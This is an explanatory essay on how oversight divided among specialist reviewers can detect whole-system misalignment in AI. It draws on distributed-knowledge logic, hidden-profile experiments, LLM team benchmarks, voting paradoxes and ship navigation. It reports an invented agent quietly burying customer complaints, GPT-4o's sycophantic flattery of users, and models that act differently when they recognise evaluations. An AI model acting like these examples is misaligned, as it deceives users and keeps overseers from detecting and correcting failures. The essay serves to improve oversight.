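# Can oversight split among narrow specialists catch whole-system misalignment?

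## What a divided team must do to see a failure of the whole

Divided oversight splits the review of an AI system among several people or AI reviewers, each of whom understands one part of it. Developers use it when a system does too many different things for one person to judge. The same system might write software, answer medical questions, handle money and work for hours with little supervision. Can a team whose members each see one part detect a failure that isn't visible in any single part? Ship's officers, physicists and aircraft engineers faced this question before AI developers did.

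In an invented example, a retailer puts an AI agent in charge of customer complaints, and three reviewers examine it. A language expert reads the conversations and finds them polite and accurate. When a customer writes again about the same broken appliance, the agent replies that it has added the message to the existing case, which is true. A database engineer finds that the agent attaches many messages to closed cases, which staff no longer open. The company's rules allow this, and the engineer can't tell whether the messages are complaints or thank-you notes. A statistician finds that the agent closes most cases within a day and that few customers open a second one. All three truthfully report no problem. Yet the agent closes cases without solving them and files every further complaint where no employee will read it.

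### Terms

The retailer's agent is misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. In a narrower sense, an AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers or users did not intend and would not endorse. The words "would not endorse" exclude welcome surprises, such as an unexpected but sound solution to a problem.

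In a system-level failure, each part passes its own check, and the problem appears only when someone considers several parts together. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that interactions among components that all work as designed are a growing cause of industrial accidents. When software contributes to an accident, it has usually done what its developers intended, in a setting where that behaviour is unsafe. In the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant, Leveson notes, the control software had features that its designers had deliberately included and that made the reaction harder for the operators to control.

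In AI, the "parts" can be components, since a deployed system usually joins one or more models to interfaces, filters and tools. They can also be aspects of behaviour, such as honesty or security, or separate changes to the training. OpenAI had a problem with combined training changes in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial individually. The company's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main training signal that had held sycophancy in check.

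*Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities from an international meeting on AI safety, calls for analysis of risks that evaluations of individual systems might miss, including those from several AI systems and humans interacting. It notes that audits this broad are still uncommon in AI.

A specialist overseer is a person or AI reviewer who can judge one part or aspect of a system reliably and the rest poorly or not at all. An integrator is a person, team or tool assigned to combine the specialists' observations into a judgement of the whole; the retailer has none. A verdict is the conclusion (pass, fail or a score) that a specialist draws from observations. The engineer, for example, observed that "many messages go to closed cases" and gave the verdict "no problem". An end-to-end test examines what the whole system does without relying on checks of its parts. The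 retailer could run one by phoning fifty customers to ask whether their appliances now work.

### Distributed knowledge

The language expert knows that the agent promises customers with unsolved problems that their message will be added to the existing case. The engineer knows that such messages go into closed cases that staff do not open. Neither knows that the agent buries complaints, though this follows from what they know together. Computer scientists and logicians call this distributed knowledge. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) says that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know that fact.

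A more exact definition uses possible situations. Each member's information rules out some situations and leaves others open. A fact is distributed knowledge in the group if it holds in every situation that no member's information rules out. Suppose a system has two components, each in mode A or mode B, so the possible situations are AA, AB, BA and BB. A reviewer who sees the first component in mode A leaves AA and AB open. A reviewer who sees the second in mode B leaves AB and BB open. Only AB is open to both, so the group has distributed knowledge that the modes differ. Neither reviewer knows this, because each leaves open a situation in which the modes agree.

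Let Rᵢ be the set of situations that member i leaves open. Member i knows a fact if it holds throughout Rᵢ. The group has distributed knowledge of the fact if it holds throughout R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ, the situations that every member leaves open. Because this intersection can be smaller than every member's own set, a group can have distributed knowledge of things that no member knows.

Halpern and Moses place distributed knowledge at the bottom of a hierarchy. Above it are facts that someone in the group knows, then facts that everyone knows, and finally common knowledge, where everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. These levels are equivalent if all the members read from one shared memory, but they differ when each member has a private memory and must send messages, as in most teams of specialists. Halpern and Moses call the move from distributed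 knowledge to knowledge that someone holds "fact discovery". Their example is detecting deadlock in a computer network, where machines wait for one another and none can proceed. An algorithm detects the deadlock by gathering information scattered across the network, and an integrator can gather what a team of reviewers knows in the same way.

The term "distributed knowledge" can mislead because, as Galimullin and Kuijer (2025) point out in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, the notion is hypothetical. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if its members could learn it by combining their information, whether or not they ever do. Logicians also disagree about what combining involves. The definition by intersection counts all the information members have, however they might convey it, while a stricter definition counts only what follows from statements they can make to one another.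 This difference matters in practice for oversight because an experienced tester may recognise that a model's manner has changed without being able to say how, and a written report will then leave out information the tester has.

When members of a team confer in pairs, none of them can assume that the others have already combined the same information. *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2026) gives an example in which Anne and Bill compare notes in private. Cath does not learn of the meeting, so she still thinks Anne may not know what the two sets of notes together imply.

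### Three kinds of failure

This kind of logic works with certainties, but reviewers of AI systems mostly have evidence of uneven strength. What reviewers need to share depends on how much of a failure one specialist can see.

A single specialist can detect some failures alone. If the retailer's agent deleted complaints outright, the database engineer would see the deletions. Such a single-view failure is not strictly a system-level failure, even if it ruins the whole system, because one part fails its own check. The team can still miss it, for example if it decides by majority vote and two specialists who found nothing wrong outvote the one who did.

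In a weak-sign failure, several specialists each see something slightly suspicious. Suppose, using made-up figures, that one system in a hundred has a certain hidden fault, so the prior odds of a fault are 1 to 99. Three specialists each notice a different sign that is three times as likely in a faulty system as in a sound one. Suppose also that the signs occur independently of one another among faulty systems, and likewise among sound ones. Each sign then multiplies the odds of a fault by three.

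| Signs combined | Odds of a fault | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1.0% |
| One | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| Two | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
| Three | 27 to 99 | 21.4% |

Suppose the team investigates whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 10%, a sensible threshold if missing a fault is about nine times as bad as investigating needlessly. Each specialist sees one sign, puts the probability at about 3%, and correctly returns a pass. Two specialists who compare notes would still put it below 10%, and only all three signs together raise it above that. An integrator learns nothing from the three passes, because a specialist who had seen no sign would also have returned a pass.

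Numerical reports would do better. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a rule for combining them when the signs are independent in the way just described. The specialists' odds are multiplied together, then divided by the prior odds once for every specialist beyond the first, because each specialist has already counted the prior. Here that means (1/33)³ ÷ (1/99)² = 27/99, the same odds that the signs themselves give. Without the division, the odds would be about 1 in 36,000, and three suspicious signs would look like strong reassurance. Averaging the three estimates would also miss the combined risk, since it returns the same 3% that each specialist reports.

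Chu and Shen tried the rule on teams of language models. Three agents each estimated the probability that a machine was faulty. Each saw a private instrument reading that was correct 70% of the time, and all saw the result of a shared inspection. With the two Qwen models they tested, combining the agents' probabilities by this rule gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings. The rule depends on the specialists having independent evidence. If the three specialists had all noticed the same entry in the same log, the right answer would be 3%, and the pooled figure of 21% would be a false alarm. An integrator therefore needs to know where each estimate came from.

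A reviewer who sees only one component cannot detect a relational failure. In the two-component example, suppose each component is in mode A or mode B with equal chance, independently of the other, and the system fails when the modes differ. A reviewer puts the chance of failure at 50% before looking, and still at 50% after seeing that the first component is in mode A, because the second is equally likely to be in either mode. The second component's reviewer also reports 50%, so the reports are the same whether the system is sound or broken, and no formula for combining them can show which it is. If the reviewers instead report the modes they saw, the two reports together show whether the system fails. When reviewers only check each component against its own specification, and either mode is allowed, both components pass whether or not the system fails.

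Chu and Shen also built a fuller version of this problem. One agent knew what a customer had ordered, another knew what the warehouse had delivered, and the team had to judge whether connector type, capacity and temperature rating were compatible. Pooling the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications to a single reader gave it in all 60. Only 18 of the 64 possible pairs are compatible under the task's rules, so answering "no" every time would be right about as often as pooling.

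Economists and computer scientists describe the difference between weak signs and relational failures in terms of substitutes and complements. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, call two pieces of information substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if they are informative only in combination. In the two-component example, learning one mode is useless unless you know the other, in which case it removes all doubt. The distinction affects how much a team can rely on agreement. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, under a precise version of the substitutes condition, when two rational and honest experts nearly agree, their estimates are also close to the one their combined information would support. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) proves a similar result for private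 information that is independent given the outcome. There is no such guarantee for complements, and the two component reviewers agree perfectly from the start even though they know nothing useful.

Discussing verdicts for longer doesn't necessarily help either. According to *We Can't Disagree Forever*, two people who start with the same assumptions and keep exchanging their probabilities will converge, but not always on the probability they would have reached by sharing their information directly.

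Actual failures probably mix weak signs with relational ones. In the retailer's case, a high rate of messages to closed cases is a little odd in itself but becomes damning only when read alongside the conversations. Chu and Shen could calculate in advance how much a team would lose by pooling probabilities because they had designed the tasks and knew exactly how the pieces of evidence were related. Overseers of a new AI system rarely know how their evidence is related, which is a strong reason for them to collect observations as well as verdicts, despite the extra reading.

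An end-to-end test avoids the pooling problem because running both components together shows directly whether they clash. But it can reveal the failure only if it produces the conditions under which the failure occurs. *Singapore Consensus 2026* reports that some AI models recognise evaluations and behave differently in them. For this reason, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, concluded that its evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

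### Four requirements

A team can catch a system-level failure from its specialists' observations only if someone observes each necessary piece, the observers pass the pieces on, someone combines them, and someone can act on the result. *The life cycle of weak signals related to safety* (Brizon and Wybo, 2009) proposes a similar sequence for industrial plants, in which a warning sign has to overcome barriers of detection, interpretation, transmission and priority setting. Putting interpretation before transmission suits a sign that already means something to the person who notices it, but in a relational failure no one can interpret the pieces until they have been passed on.

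The team must first make the relevant observations, because pooling cannot supply any that are missing. If no one at the retailer had examined the database, the team would not have had even distributed knowledge of the fault. Areas between assignments can easily go unchecked because each specialist assumes that another is looking. A hazard can also go unchecked because no one has thought of it. For example, when OpenAI released the sycophantic update, none of its deployment evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

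Specialists have difficulty passing on the right information because they do not know which of their many observations matter to others. Chu and Shen isolated this difficulty by giving one agent a table of 16 or 64 service decisions and another agent the code of the one decision that mattered. Under a tight limit on message length, a fixed rule that sent as many entries as would fit led to 74 correct answers out of 100. When the agent with the code asked first, the team got all 100 right. The advantage disappeared once the table was compact enough to send whole. An integrator who can question the specialists therefore has an advantage over one who only receives reports, at least when the reports cannot contain everything. Psychologists study the same problem in people using hidden-profile tasks, in which a group can find the best answer only if members share facts that each alone holds.

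Combining observations takes both reasoning capacity and knowledge of how the parts interact. In a larger version of the lookup task, the final reader received a complete table of 1,024 entries but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. With a larger allowance for reasoning, it answered all 25. More reasoning would not help an integrator who did not know that differing modes cause a failure. The integrator also needs the rule that connects the observations, and in a team of narrow specialists that rule may fall outside everyone's field. Sometimes tools and procedures do part of this work. Distributed cognition studies thinking as something that people, tools and procedures do together.

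To act on signs of a failure, a team needs authority and a threshold for action that the available evidence can meet. Before OpenAI released its GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company weighed this against good evaluation scores and favourable reactions from a small group of users, and launched the update. It began withdrawing it four days later, and afterwards committed to blocking launches because of qualitative signals even when the measurements look good.

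## Committees that hold all the evidence and still miss the answer

A committee can have every fact it needs and the authority to act, yet still choose wrongly because its members never put the facts together. Psychologists have studied this failure since the 1980s with hidden-profile tasks, which usually divide the facts so that each member's share favours a poor option.

### The student president experiment

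Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students at Miami University to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, such as a hobby, a grade average or a position on dormitory visiting hours, which other people had rated beforehand. Candidate A had eight good attributes, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. Stasser and Titus call A the best candidate only in the sense that the available information favoured him on balance, since such questions usually have no provably correct answer.

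Each student read about the candidates alone, privately recorded which one they preferred, and then met in a group of four to agree on a choice. In 18 groups, every member read all the information. In 21 others, each member's description left out most of A's strengths and most of B's weaknesses, although the four descriptions together contained all the information.

| | A's good points | A's bad points | B's good points | B's bad points |
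|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's description | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| All four descriptions combined | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In 18 other groups, two members received descriptions that favoured B and two received descriptions that favoured C. Stasser and Titus expected this disagreement to make the groups examine the evidence more closely. They also told all participants that others in their group might have information they lacked.

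Of the groups with full descriptions, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups that had partial descriptions and reached a decision, only seven (18%) chose A. Disagreement didn't help, since the groups divided between B and C chose A slightly less often than the groups that leaned towards B, though the difference was not significant. In the groups that leaned towards B, discussion strengthened the initial preference for B, raising the share of members who held it from 61% to 75%.

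Early support largely decided which candidate a group chose. Across the experiment, 47 groups began with one candidate ahead, and 43 of them chose that candidate. All seven groups that chose A from partial descriptions included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

### Why discussion favours what everyone knows

Stasser and Titus explain the result with a model they call biased sampling. People mention only some of what they know, so a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, independently of the others. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 30% of the time, while a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). In a group of eight, a fact that everyone knows comes up 94% of the time, but a fact that only one member knows still comes up 30% of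 the time.

Preferences add a second bias, because people more easily recall facts that support their favourite and feel expected to argue for it. In the groups with partial descriptions, most facts known to only one member counted against the front-runner, so both biases tended to keep those facts out of the discussion. Memory tests are consistent with this explanation. After the discussion, members of these groups recalled more of the winner's good points than before, although most had already read those points. They did not recall significantly more of the winner's bad points, even though their colleagues could have told them several new ones.

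Repetition can mislead a group even when its members share every fact. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two candidates. Candidate A has six merits and three faults, and B has three merits and six faults. All the judges know A's faults and B's merits, but each knows only a different two of A's merits and a different two of B's faults. If each judge reads out a full list, the group hears six mentions of A's merits and nine of A's faults, but nine mentions of B's merits and six of B's faults. Judges who count mentions will therefore choose B, even though counting separate facts would favor A.

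In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked three-person groups to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the groups' decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed, not on how much they talked about shared facts.

But people can also hear the missing facts and fail to change their minds. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested people individually in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*. Participants first read partial information about job candidates, then read the record of a discussion that revealed all the facts. They still hardly ever solved the hidden profile, because they judged the new facts according to the preference they had already formed. A later comparison with real groups gave a milder estimate, that almost half of all groups would fail for this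 reason alone. A committee that shares all its evidence after its members have made up their minds may therefore still miss the answer.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) meta-analyzed 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when everyone had full information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. The same summary reports that larger groups typically talk for longer and spend more of the discussion on shared information, but don't necessarily bring up more of what only one member knows or make better decisions. This is a problem for anyone dividing a review among specialists, because each added specialist brings new facts but makes it harder for any one fact to be heard.

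### Disagreement, advocacy and knowing whom to ask

Genuine disagreement is among the better-supported remedies, despite its failure in the student president experiment. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a choice among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the right candidate. Groups that began in disagreement succeeded significantly more often, even when no member had initially preferred the right candidate. It is unclear why the two experiments differ, but Stasser and Titus's groups, which were split evenly between two poor candidates, may have treated the choice as a contest between those two.

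A group without real disagreement can appoint someone to argue against the favourite. In the *Uncovering hidden profiles* experiment, groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion. They also had more personal conflict, which might make a good decision harder to carry out. The benefit of a devil's advocate may shrink when the shared facts point more strongly to the wrong option. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues studied a procedure in which members argue for assigned options. It brought out more shared and more unshared information. Given Winquist and Larson's result, only the extra unshared information should improve the decision.

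Delaying the first vote is a natural remedy, since early front-runners usually won in Stasser and Titus's groups, but their design suggests that a delay would help little unless members exchanged facts before forming opinions. Members had recorded their preferences in private before they met, and those preferences predicted the result without any opening vote. Exchanging facts that early is difficult when each member has spent weeks examining one part of a system.

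Preparing members before a meeting is easier to arrange. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary drawing on work by Wittenbaum and colleagues (2004), reports that people mention more of what only they know if told to try to recall relevant information beforehand. It also recommends making members aware of one another's expertise.

Psychologists call a group's knowledge of who knows what its transactive memory, a concept that Daniel Wegner set out in 1987. In a household, one partner may remember the birthdays and the other the insurance policies, and each knows what to ask the other. In a review team, transactive memory would let the chair put a specific question to the one person who could answer it. It also lets a listener recognise that an unfamiliar fact comes from someone with reason to know it.

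People who already know one another should have more of this knowledge. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale compared groups of acquaintances with groups of strangers in *Group composition and decision making*. Each group tried to identify the right suspect in a criminal case. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When each member held several unique clues, groups of acquaintances and groups of two acquaintances and a stranger did better than groups of strangers. The strangers tended to add up opinions, while the acquaintances pooled information. The experiment supports the idea of transactive memory but doesn't isolate it, since acquaintances may also find it easier to interrupt or contradict one another.

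### Hidden profiles for language models

Teams of AI agents in a 2025 study also left facts unshared. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of language models. They wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies with people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. They kept only the 57 generated tasks that GPT-4.1 got right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given one agent's share.

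In one task, villagers must escape a flood by a bridge to West City, a tunnel to East Town or a road to North Hill. All four agents know that both towns are ready to receive people and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. The first two facts together rule out the bridge and the other two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the road. These facts matter because of how they fit together, as in a relational failure, whereas the merits and faults of student politicians simply add up.

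Li and colleagues gave their three handwritten tasks to people as well, recruiting 96 participants for 15-minute text chats in groups of four.

| Accuracy on the three tasks | Split facts, before discussion | Split facts, after discussion | All facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion helped both, but both still did much worse than one person or agent with all the facts. On the full benchmark, 15 models averaged 30.1% after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with complete information. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, with 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% as a single agent with complete information. Models that reasoned well alone did not reliably do well in groups. Some versions of GPT-5, for example, answered well alone but did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini.

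Li and colleagues tested whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them by making every agent disclose everything in its first message. On a sample of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The models could use the facts once they had them, whereas Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants read a complete exchange and kept their first opinion. An agent that summarised each round of discussion could include only facts that had already been mentioned, and it helped much less, bringing GPT-4.1 to 24.1% and Gemini-2.5-Flash to 71.3%.

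Simple changes to the discussion had mixed effects. On the three handwritten tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Extending the discussion from 15 rounds to 20 lowered accuracy from 23.3% to 13.3%. Prompting one agent in four to dissent roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy, to 49.2%, but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%, presumably because its agents were already sharing information well. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by almost nothing in groups of seven. The exact trend is uncertain because each of the larger group sizes had only five tasks, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

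A short protocol that delayed the vote and required dissent worked better. For two rounds, each agent had to offer one or two relevant facts and a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the 18 sampled tasks, GPT-4.1 rose from 3.7% to 80.0%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash from 17.3% to 72.7%. The same models scored about 34% and 55% on the full benchmark, so those starting points are strangely low and the true gain is probably smaller than it looks. The tasks also suit the protocol. An agent in the flood task has only eight facts, one of them unique, and is very likely to mention the unique one within a few tries. A specialist who has read thousands of transcripts has far more facts to choose from, and forcing them to disclose everything would overwhelm the other members.

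Some researchers have therefore tried to make the agents, or the system that coordinates them, look for what is missing. *BASIS* (2026) reruns the 65 tasks with agents instructed to consider what the others may know or lack, and to separate reported observations from interpretations. *Consilience* (2026) steers the discussion by having the system decide at each point whether to ask for missing evidence, clarify a disagreement, challenge an unsupported conclusion or stop. Both give the AI system a job that good chairs of human committees already do.

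### Honest votes that contradict one another

Reviewers who have shared all their facts may still disagree, so the team needs a way to combine their judgements into one decision. Suppose a release is safe only if the model refuses dangerous requests (P) and outsiders cannot steal it (Q). Three reviewers vote honestly.

| | P holds? | Q holds? | Release safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
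| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition, and a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The team will release the model if it votes on the conditions and draws the conclusion, but not if it votes on the conclusion directly. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts. Two of three judges may find that a contract existed, and two may find that the defendant's conduct breached it, while only one finds the defendant liable.

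*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma and gives a more extreme example. Three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions, so every condition passes by two votes to one, although all three workers oppose giving up the pay rise. A safety board that decided each of three conditions by majority vote could likewise approve a release that every member thought unsafe.

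Changing the size of the required majority does not remove the problem, as List and Pettit prove. They consider any method that turns the members' yes-or-no judgements into group judgements on P, on Q, on "both P and Q" and on "not both". They want the group to be as rational as its members. It should accept either each proposition or its negation (completeness), never both (consistency), and it should accept whatever follows from the propositions it accepts (deductive closure). They also impose three conditions on the method:

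- Universal domain: the method works for every combination of individual judgements, provided each member is rational in the same sense.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap their judgements with one another.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No method satisfies all of these requirements. For three reviewers, the votes in the table are enough to prove it. Two reviewers accept P, two accept Q and two accept "not both". Under anonymity and systematicity only the number of supporters counts, so the group must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept "both P and Q", which implies the P it has rejected. Adding pairs of reviewers, one who accepts both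 conditions and one who accepts neither, extends the argument to any larger odd number. With an even number, half can accept "both" and half "not both", so the method must accept both propositions, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) reviews later results that generalize the difficulty. Majority voting can produce contradictions whenever the questions include a set of three or more propositions that cannot all be true together but would be consistent if any one were removed. Dropping anonymity alone doesn't help much, because for the kind of questions considered here it leaves only dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the judgements of one fixed member.

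A team must therefore give something up. It can hope that its members' views fall into a pattern that avoids the problem. Suppose the reviewers can be ordered, for example from most cautious to most permissive, so that for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of those who reject it. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. Specialists from different fields have little reason to fit such an order. In the release example, reviewers 2 and 3 are equally cautious but worry about different things.

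The team can also require more than a simple majority and leave some questions open. List gives the threshold for avoiding contradictions: support must exceed (k − 1)/k, where k is the size of the largest set of propositions on the agenda that contradict each other together but become consistent if any one is removed. In the release example the set is P, Q and "unsafe", so k is 3 and each proposition needs more than two thirds of the votes. None gets that many, so the team reaches no verdict. With ten conditions for safety instead of two, the threshold rises to ten elevenths, or about 91%. A team can accept frequent deadlock if it has agreed that deadlock means no release.

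Another method picks the consistent set of judgements that differs least from the members' judgements. In the release example, it gives a three-way tie because each reviewer's judgements differ from the others' by the same total amount.

A group that votes on the conditions and deduces the conclusion gives up systematicity, because it no longer treats the conclusion like the other propositions. List considers relaxing this requirement the most promising way out in general. It lets the group give reasons for its decision. But the group must first agree on which propositions count as premises, and List and Pettit point out that people often don't. One reviewer may reason from P and Q to safety, while another is so sure the system is unsafe that they conclude one of the conditions must fail. The second reviewer may have noticed a hazard that the list of conditions omits, and a vote on the listed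 conditions would discard that warning.

List and Pettit find anonymity compelling for groups in general, but it is hard to defend in a team of narrow specialists. If reviewer 3 is the only one who can judge whether the model refuses dangerous requests, two colleagues who know little about it should not outvote that reviewer on P. The team could instead let the relevant specialist settle each condition, which would block the release in the example. But the team would then depend on one person for each condition, and a mistaken "yes" could pass unnoticed.

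The theorem covers only yes-or-no judgements, but a similar problem arises with degrees of confidence. A reviewer who thinks P and Q are independent and each 70% likely should think there is only a 49% chance that both are true. If ten independent conditions each have a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 60%. A rule that approves each part once it seems likely enough can therefore approve a whole that probably fails.

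Voting on conditions also gives reviewers a reason to lie. Reviewer 3 accepts Q but thinks the release is unsafe because P fails. By voting against Q as well, Reviewer 3 turns the majority against Q and stops the release. List reports that a method prevents this kind of manipulation only if it judges each proposition separately and extra support for a proposition never counts against it. But judging propositions separately also leads majority voting into contradiction. A team that votes on conditions can at least ask reviewers to show the observations behind their votes, which makes a false "no" harder to defend.

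## A ship's navigation team that corrected itself

The committees in the hidden-profile experiments had to combine their facts by talking, but a ship's navigation team can also draw its facts on a chart. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) describes how such teams worked on US Navy ships in the 1980s, before GPS was in general use. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist and racing-yacht navigator who worked for a Navy research centre in San Diego, recorded the crews as they worked. He gave the ship in the book a false name, the *Palau*.

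Hutchins became interested in navigation on an earlier voyage, while aboard to study the steam plant. A chief boiler technician told him that in 21 years on Navy ships he had never been on deck when a ship arrived in port or left it. Hutchins spent the end of the voyage on the bridge, where he counted 61 engine and helm orders in the last 75 minutes. The technicians below carried out the engine orders without seeing the harbour.

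Hutchins came to think that researchers should study this kind of work as distributed cognition, treating the whole team as one system. He thought that the way a group is organised gives it abilities that no one could predict from those of its members. A navigation team near shore can do calculations that would overwhelm any one of its members, unlike the hidden-profile groups, which did worse than one person with all the facts.

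### One position fix

On the open sea, one person can work out the ship's position. Near shore, a team of up to ten does it, usually every three minutes, as Keller and Bazerman describe in *Review Symposium* (1996). The sailor in charge chooses three landmarks that appear on the chart. At a signal over the intercom, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship sight the landmarks through telescopic instruments and read each landmark's bearing (its direction in degrees clockwise from north) on a scale linked to the ship's gyrocompass. The recorder writes the three bearings in a log and repeats them aloud. For each bearing, the plotter sets a long-armed protractor and draws a line on the chart through the landmark. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water. The team also uses the ship's heading and speed to estimate where the ship will be at the next fix, a method called dead reckoning.

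The ship should lie on all three lines. Any two will cross and give a position even if one bearing is wrong, so the third serves as a check. Small inaccuracies usually make the lines form a small triangle instead of meeting at a point. A large triangle means at least one bearing is probably wrong.

Suppose the ship is at the south-west corner of a square with sides of two nautical miles and a landmark at each of the other corners. The correct bearings are 000°, 045° and 090°. If a sailor reads 050° instead of 045°, the line plotted from that bearing passes about 460 metres from the point where the other two cross. The sailor has no reason to notice the error, because 050° looks as reasonable as 045°. The plotter can see that the three lines don't meet, even though the landmark itself may not be visible from the plotting table.

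The plotter draws the bearings as lines, which lets one person see knowledge that was spread across the team. Each bearing places the ship somewhere along one line, so the ship should be where the three lines intersect. If one bearing is badly wrong, no position fits all three.

The chart therefore replaces much of what an integrator would do, because it puts observations from different people into one form and makes conflicts between them visible. In a passage that the sociologist Bruno Latour quotes in the *Review Symposium*, Hutchins argues that tools like these turn the task into a different problem that calls for different abilities, rather than amplifying anyone's mental abilities. The plotter doesn't need trigonometry to see that three lines fail to meet. But the method works only because the bearing takers report observations instead of verdicts.

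A large triangle doesn't show which bearing is wrong, since each corner is where a different pair of lines cross. The plotter can ask for new bearings, or check which corner best fits the measured depth and the position estimated by dead reckoning.

Some errors produce no triangle, so three observers who rely on one faulty instrument can agree on a wrong position. In the example of the square, suppose the gyrocompass is off by 5°, so that the three bearings come out as 005°, 050° and 095°. The lines still meet at a single point, because the ship and the three landmarks all lie on one circle, but that point is about 460 metres from the ship. With most other arrangements of landmarks, the same compass error would produce a triangle, though it might be a small one.

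The depth of the water offers some protection, because measuring it doesn't require a compass. A contributor to the mariners' forum discussion *The Technology of Team Navigation*, who saw this work on Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987, recalls that a second team elsewhere in the ship plotted its position by radar at the same time. The bridge could compare the two plots, and could switch to radar if fog hid the landmarks.

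### Knowing one another's jobs

The triangle catches only errors that reach the chart and spoil the fix. Sailors also catch one another's mistakes by watching and listening. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, studied teams on several ships, using notes, audio recordings and some video. They found surprisingly high rates of error, but the teams detected and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves. Someone who saw only the finished positions would not have suspected so many mistakes.

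Seifert and Hutchins argue that to detect an error, a person must have access to some sign of it, know enough to recognise it, and be paying attention. Detection also depends on how the person thinks about the work. A bearing taker may treat a bearing as three digits on a scale, while the plotter has to treat it as a direction across the harbour. The plotter is therefore more likely to notice something odd when a bearing points inland but the landmark is out to sea.

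The necessary knowledge comes from the way sailors are promoted. Beginners take bearings and other measurements, and with experience they move on to jobs that process them. Information moves in the same order, from the instruments to the recorder and the plotter. Anyone who receives a faulty number has therefore usually done the job that produced it, and can guess what went wrong. Seifert and Hutchins call this arrangement especially favourable for finding errors, but they saw no sign that anyone had intended it.

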